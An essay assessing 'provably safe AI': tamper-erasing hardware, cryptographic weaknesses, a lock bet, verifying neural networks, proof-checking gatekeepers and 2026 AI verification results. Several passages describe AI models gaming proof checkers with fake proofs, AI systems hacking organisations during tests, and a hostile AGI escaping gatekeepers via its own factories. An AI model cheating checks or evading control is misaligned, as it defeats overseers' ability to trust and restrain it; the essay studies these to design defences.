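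Manufacturers have tried several fixes for Rowhammer, but attackers have found ways round them. Omohundro proposes a formal model of the chip's electrical and material physics, from which a verifier could work out every dangerous access pattern. AI would then rewrite existing software so that it provably never produces those patterns. This would be an improvement and would protect chips already in use. But researchers would be writing the model after discovering the attack, and the proof would cover only the disturbances they included. An attack that used another physical effect could still succeed.

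### Hardware that erases its own keys

In a December 2023 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark went further and said that harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics. To achieve this, he and Omohundro propose hardware called a provable contract. A secure chip holds a secret cryptographic key that the device needs in order to work, and checks each request against fixed rules. Sensors watch for changes in temperature, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields. If they detect tampering, the chip erases the key and the device stops working.

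Such a key would also partly answer Dickson's fifth challenge. A buyer could send the device a random number, even over a network, and have it sign the number with its key. A correct signature would show that the key was still there and, if the sensors work, that nobody had opened the device since the factory installed the key. The check doesn't protect the buyer from the factory, which could install a back door and a genuine key together.

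Tegmark and Omohundro knew this, and their paper describes a "demonically clever" attack in which somebody hides an extra capacitor in a chip. Each use of a rare instruction charges the capacitor a little, until it opens a back door. They suggest secure factories, records of where each chip has been, and designs that are easier to inspect. They cite Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected part of its chips, as an existing step in this direction, but don't present it as provably secure.

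The paper lists most of what provable contracts need as unsolved problems. Researchers would have to bound the error in treating a physical object as a computation, make sensors whose readings people can trust, and prove that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. Goldhaber and Omohundro also concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. Erasing the key stops a thief from using the device, but it gives a saboteur an easy way to disable it. That risk is worth accepting for a DNA synthesizer, but it may not be for a hospital ventilator or a power station.

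### The mathematics behind the keys

Even perfect hardware would rely on cryptography, and most cryptography rests on unproved mathematical assumptions, as Omohundro acknowledged in Dickson's thread. Cryptographers' proofs take as an axiom that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. If no such functions exist, many systems with security proofs may be insecure. Omohundro called the assumptions behind public-key cryptography, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, "much dicier".

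Some methods need no such assumption. If a sender combines a message with a random key of the same length and uses that key only once, no one without the key can learn anything about the message's contents, however powerful their computer. But the sender and recipient must first share the whole key in secret. Omohundro wanted methods like this to be used more widely, though he admitted they were less convenient.

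Events in late 2026 showed that his worry was justified. The AI company Anthropic had found new results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several standards meant to withstand quantum computers rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. On 30 November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed the results in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. For lattices of a fixed rank, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n to the power log n, where n measures the size of each structured part. Ignoring constants, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps when n is 1,024, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

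The constants matter a great deal. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two American standards built on such lattices. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts, so the improvement for large n doesn't directly apply to them. The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether that will threaten the standards. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

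On 3 December, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) responded that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to adopt them much faster. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. These weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always been there. The companies withheld their methods and said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected.

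For a provable contract, this kind of failure is worse than a break-in. A DNA synthesizer that makes only signed sequences would accept a forged signature, and its sensors would detect nothing because nobody had touched it. The proof about its software would still be valid. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that owners can replace a scheme quickly. Both would help provable contracts, but a device has to check that each update is genuine, usually by its signature, so its owners would need to replace a weak scheme before an attacker could forge an update.

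### The wager on an unpickable lock

The eighth project in *Provably Safe AI* is a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked, which would test these arguments on something small. In an ordinary lock, the parts that touch the key also check whether it is correct, so a picker can feel how they respond and work out the right shape. Omohundro suggested giving these jobs to two physically separate parts. One would read the key's shape and pass it to the other, which would sit out of the picker's reach and check it. The parts the picker could touch would then carry no information about the correct key.

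The specification has to define picking. One commenter asked whether the definition would include using an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Omohundro replied that this depends on the adversary class, and that the most secure systems should resist anything that obeys the laws of physics. Another commenter thought a good definition was a large part of the task, and that the bettors should let an arbiter judge it.

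Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and predicted that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber took the bet, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- By the end of 2026 there must be a formally verified design, with a proof that nobody can pick the lock mechanically, and at least three consistent physical copies. Otherwise Hatfield-Dodds wins.
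- Goldhaber wins if, by the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. One success wins the bet for Hatfield-Dodds.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different secure keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to an agreed charity.
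- Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team, who posts as Raemon, settles disputes, and expected to defer to a vote of his colleagues.

If the lock had only the minimum of 1,000 keys, someone with the adjustable device that the commenter imagined could try them all in under three hours, at ten seconds each. A proof that the lock reveals nothing about its key would still be correct, so whether the lock had been picked would depend on the definition. The designers would have to allow many more keys, limit attempts, or persuade the arbiter that trying every key isn't picking.

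Leaving aside a neutral result, Goldhaber needs a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%, to break even on the bet. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10% because he had expected at least one relevant project to start in the previous six months and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work.

Hobbyists have meanwhile kept building locks without proofs. In May 2026, Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* reported that a lock picker had opened a supposedly unpickable lock by filing a blank key for more than an hour, guided by the marks the pins left on it. The article mentions no formal verification, and the lock's pins press on the key itself, contrary to Omohundro's principle, so its defeat has no bearing on the bet. A 2020 lock by the YouTube channel Stuff Made Here is a closer comparison. According to a reader's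 comment on Hackaday, it copied the key's shape to separate pins and checked those, but another lock picker found several easy ways to open it. Separating the key from the pins being checked is evidently not enough unless the rest of the mechanism is sound, and a proof would have to cover that too.

As of 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the first deadline, nobody appears to have published a verified lock design. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to design one, he will have been right that the idea would attract little work, but the result won't show whether such a lock is possible.

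## Can AI supply the proofs, and has it made infrastructure safer?

Goldhaber and Omohundro's plan needs far more proofs than people could write by hand, so it depends on AI to write them. Most of these proofs would be about software and machines, not about the AI. But one of the fourteen projects aimed to give machine-learning methods themselves provable bounds, and it was soon challenged.

### Why bounds on neural networks become useless

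In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would complete this project with bounds tight enough to matter. He doubted that anyone could model graphics processors that give slightly different results from run to run, or their various formats for storing fractions. Omohundro declined to bet but saw no obstacle in principle. He replied that the formats have exact definitions and that the ranges in a proof can allow for the variation between runs.

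Those ranges are hard to keep narrow. A verifier can improve on the bounds of −1 and 1 for Omohundro's x − x by cutting the input, which runs from 0 to 1, into ten slices. In the slice from 0.3 to 0.4, the lowest possible result is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the highest is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Every other slice gives the same range, so the overall bounds shrink to −0.1 and 0.1. With n slices the bounds are ±1/n, so adding slices brings them arbitrarily close to the true answer of 0.

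The verifier has to slice every input, so each added input multiplies the number of pieces to check. At ten slices per input, twelve inputs make 10¹² pieces, which take more than eleven days to check at a million a second, and fifty inputs make 10⁵⁰. Discarding regions already shown to be safe helps only if most regions are easy to clear. A large language model passes thousands of numbers from each layer to the next, far more than the fifty inputs in this example.

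Simple interval bounds also become looser with depth. Suppose a layer takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs x + y and x − y. A second identical layer then outputs 2x and 2y. The true values therefore double every two layers, while the interval bounds double at every layer. If x and y start between −1 and 1, the true values after 20 layers lie within ±1,024, but the bounds are ±1,048,576. A verifier could easily detect the cancellation in this example, but in a real network it would have to find a vast number of such relations.

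A commenter raised a worse problem, which better bounds can't fix. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The commenter thought that an attacker who controlled the order of such sums in today's AI systems could push a model into dangerous behaviour. If that is right, the model isn't safe against this attacker, so no prover can prove that it is.

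Hatfield-Dodds repeated the point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he said that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. In a reply in early 2025, Omohundro agreed that the approach was unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

### How a gatekeeper works

Omohundro's alternative is to check the network's proposed actions and leave the network itself alone. For example, suppose an AI has to design a controller for the mass on a spring, with mass m and stiffness k. The controller pushes on the mass with a force F, and the mass must never move more than 0.1 metres from rest.

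1. People write the world model, which is the equation ma = −kx + F, where a is the acceleration. They set k at 100 newtons per metre and the starting energy at no more than 0.5 joules. They also write the specification, that x never exceeds 0.1 metres in size.
2. The AI proposes a controller that always pushes against the motion, F = −cv, where v is the speed and direction of motion and c is a positive number. With it comes a proof based on the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx².
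3. The checker works through the proof. The energy changes at the rate v(ma + kx), and putting in the model's equation turns this into −cv², which is never positive. The energy therefore stays at or below 0.5 joules, and the mass stays within 0.1 metres.
4. The gatekeeper connects this exact controller to the motor. Had the AI proposed F = +cv, which pushes with the motion, the energy would have grown, the proof would have failed and the motor would have stayed off.

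Checking the proof doesn't depend on how the AI came up with the idea of using energy. Finding a quantity that never increases can take great ingenuity, but confirming that energy never increases took one line of algebra. Long proofs are also easier to check than to find. If a prover can choose among ten moves at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 steps, but the checker processes only the one it receives. Omohundro would accept designs from untrusted AIs competing in a market. He wrote that an AI that can't supply a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting."

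### Too late, too slow or too costly

In the spring example, people supplied the equation, the stiffness and the starting energy. Dickson's fourth challenge in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that AI, even AGI, is unlikely to make a large difference to this modelling work until it is too late. How much faster proving helps depends on how much of a project's time goes into proofs. If proofs take 80% of the time and modelling takes 20%, instant proofs make the project five times faster. If the shares are reversed, they make it only 1.25 times faster. Software is closer to the first case, because a program's text and the processor's manual already contain most of the model. Modelling a virus in a human body is an extreme example of the second.

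A commenter on the post thought that replacing the world's infrastructure would take a Manhattan Project of at least five to ten years, even with help from powerful AI. The commenter accepted Omohundro's point that AIs would do most of the work, but expected people's habits and physical equipment to cause delays. Omohundro called the human response "the great unknown", but noted how quickly technology companies were building data centres.

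One commenter had already predicted that developers who demanded proofs for every dangerous use would fall behind their competitors. Hatfield-Dodds gave a reason in his talk. He said explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so nobody will be able to replace some risky systems with verified code. Tegmark offered a conjecture in reply to this kind of worry in November 2025, in another talk called *Provably Safe AI*. He expects the fraction of knowledge that can be written down as code to keep growing with intelligence, since cats can write down none of what they know and people can write down a modest fraction. If so, a superintelligent network could turn much of its skill into ordinary programs. He presented no other evidence for the trend.

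Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that AI confined to answering questions won't stay confined, because somebody will turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action, sends the answer to a robot and repeats. Omohundro replied in 2025 that the danger of such agents is the reason for verified infrastructure. He admitted that control would be simpler if dangerous AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, and that, judging by recent small models, a phone might be enough.

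A gatekeeper controls only the machines that have one. A commenter under Dickson's essay pointed out that a hostile AGI could build its own factories underground or off the planet. Omohundro called the problem potentially huge. His designs for a stable future require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that happens to be the most dangerous.

### The forecasts two years on

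AI theorem proving arrived when the post's forecast said it would, which was about August 2026. Jake Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) recounts that mathematicians were that month studying an OpenAI system's new results, which came with independently checkable proofs. Omohundro had told Dickson's readers that this level of skill would "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

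Verified programming also improved. Tegmark's group tested what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes only the formal specification and the AI writes the program and the proof. In 2025 the AI systems succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing code correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The group was also verifying Signal, which Tegmark expected to become the first formally verified messaging app.

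By October 2026 the work had moved from benchmarks to widely shared code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers based the specifications on fuzz tests that programmers had already written for these libraries. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test into a statement about every input of up to 64 megabytes, which covers more than 2 to the power 500 million possible inputs, and Claude proved the statement for the compiled code.

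According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed some 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction, which is more than any team of people would write. During this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

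Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering everything a Linux process does when it runs one program on an x86 processor. AI models worked on it with guidance from human experts. Both projects verify compiled code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine the result.

This is much of what Goldhaber and Omohundro hoped AI would do, though in their scenario an open model, Llama 4, did it in 2025. It is also strong evidence against the view that AI help would come too late for software.

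### The vulnerabilities that remained

The scenario's main prediction, that software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear, did not come true. Anthropic's researchers wrote in October 2026 that most software is full of bugs that AI can now easily find and exploit. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI systems had hacked other organisations' computers during tests.

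The new proofs cover only a small part of the problem. They establish that a program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, when it starts from any of 239 particular entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that they assume a model of Linux on RISC-V, an open processor design. Leip notes that x86 is much more common, and a proof about RISC-V instructions doesn't carry over to x86, which uses different instructions.

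The specification is also weak, in the same way as the first one for Abs, because a library that quit at once without reading its input would satisfy it. Software can also do the wrong thing without crashing, as when a login program accepts an expired password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these errors logic bugs and explains that automated tools seldom notice them because they break rules that nobody wrote down. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. AI can prove more when the rule is written down. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format.

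Some defenders see less need for proofs. According to a statement that LWN (2026) quoted in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model equals the best human security researchers, and attackers lose their long-term advantage once everybody can find bugs easily, since defenders can find and fix them too. This could work for software whose owners install updates promptly. But owners can't know from searching alone when they have found the last bug. They would need a proof for that, and it would cover only one kind of bug.

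In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. This result needn't conflict with Omohundro's argument for proofs, which relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. A limit on what any fixed set of defences can achieve for AI in general doesn't stop engineers from proving that a particular library never overruns its memory.

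### Who wants the proofs

Goldhaber and Omohundro expected a blackout or banking collapse to create demand for secure infrastructure. The summer's hacking disclosures were neither, and they fit the Manifold market's definition of a warning shot poorly because they were separate incidents at several companies rather than one event.

They did prompt some calls for verification. Taylor cited them in arguing for public testing tools with formal checks built in, though he runs a company in this business. Specialists were already interested. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) set the agenda for a meeting on 13 August about using formal methods to protect AI-enabled security systems and critical infrastructure. The organisers had probably planned the meeting before the first disclosures, which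 came only about two weeks before it.

The clearest commitment comes from ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, and it also predates the incidents. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 by seeking international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, a goal close to Omohundro's. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely agreement has become less likely. ARIA, a leading funder of the gatekeeper idea, therefore no longer counts on governments to require it. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools, because general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected. This move supports the post's advice to prepare for future tools instead of building with today's.

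One ARIA-funded team is working on the software that runs language models for many customers at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes this project, Keystone, which aims to provide machine-checked guarantees that, for example, one customer's queries stay separate from another's on a shared graphics processor. In its call for proposals, ARIA justified such work by saying that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

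These programmes partly answer Wei Dai's question about whether formal-methods experts think it feasible to define AI-driven attacks and the defences against them. Some experts clearly think it is feasible for software components. Kathleen Fisher led HACMS, a US military programme whose verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA chose her as its chief executive from February 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. The fuzz-test proofs give a concrete example of the kind of definition Dai asked for, in which the attacker may send any file up to 64 megabytes and the program must not crash.

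The experts are more cautious about whole systems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre with formally verified parts that engineers could build today, but its limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for most uses. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists, and that AI may not change this. Ammann lists as an open question how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity. None of this work defines the attacks on voting, public opinion or biology that worried Dai most.

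### Can a false proof get through?

As AI writes longer proofs, people depend more on the checker. The 300-line MetaMath checker is small enough to read in an afternoon, but most current AI work uses larger systems such as Lean. A Lean file can run its own code while Lean processes it and can change what the word "theorem" means, so a hostile proof can attack the software around the checker. In 2026 a researcher also exploited a bug in Lean's core to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Reviewers who read the proof spotted the trick quickly.

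Two formal-methods specialists then bet $256 on whether a subtler fake would appear within a year. To count, the fake proof must come from an AI, concern a significant result, and pass Comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a trusted statement without running the proof's own code. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it, and the flaw must stay hidden for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in how somebody wrote the theorem.

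One of the two specialists expects a fake proof because companies reward AI models for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained this way often learn to cheat. The other, who reviews Lean code for a living, also expects cheating but thinks people will catch it sooner, because they can inspect a proof in many ways. For example, rewriting the faulty definition from the Collatz trick as ordinary code immediately produces an error.

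An automatic gatekeeper would need to meet a stricter standard than this bet. It couldn't spend two days consulting experts, and if it accepted a false proof for even a second, a machine could start. Running several independently written checkers would help, provided they don't share a flaw.

Flaws can also lie outside what the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz testing a verified version of zlib exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software every compiled Lean program needs. The program could therefore be open to attack even if the proof about zlib was valid.

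### A test on deployed code

A project now under way will test some of this. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel with AI help, faster than people could by hand. The lines carry out the handshake that lets two computers agree on secret keys in WireGuard, a system for private network connections. The proof would have to show that the code follows the whole protocol and has no memory errors. Success would answer the complaint that AI proves only weak properties of software already in use.

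It wouldn't show that attackers do less damage. To show that, operators would have to install verified components, and investigators would have to compare break-in rates on those networks with rates on similar networks without them. The count should include break-ins through stolen passwords and badly configured servers, since attackers will use whatever ways in remain. A clearly lower rate on the networks with verified components would support Omohundro's claim that each verified system leaves less to exploit. If the rates were the same, money spent on proofs would do more good elsewhere, at least until the other ways in were closed.
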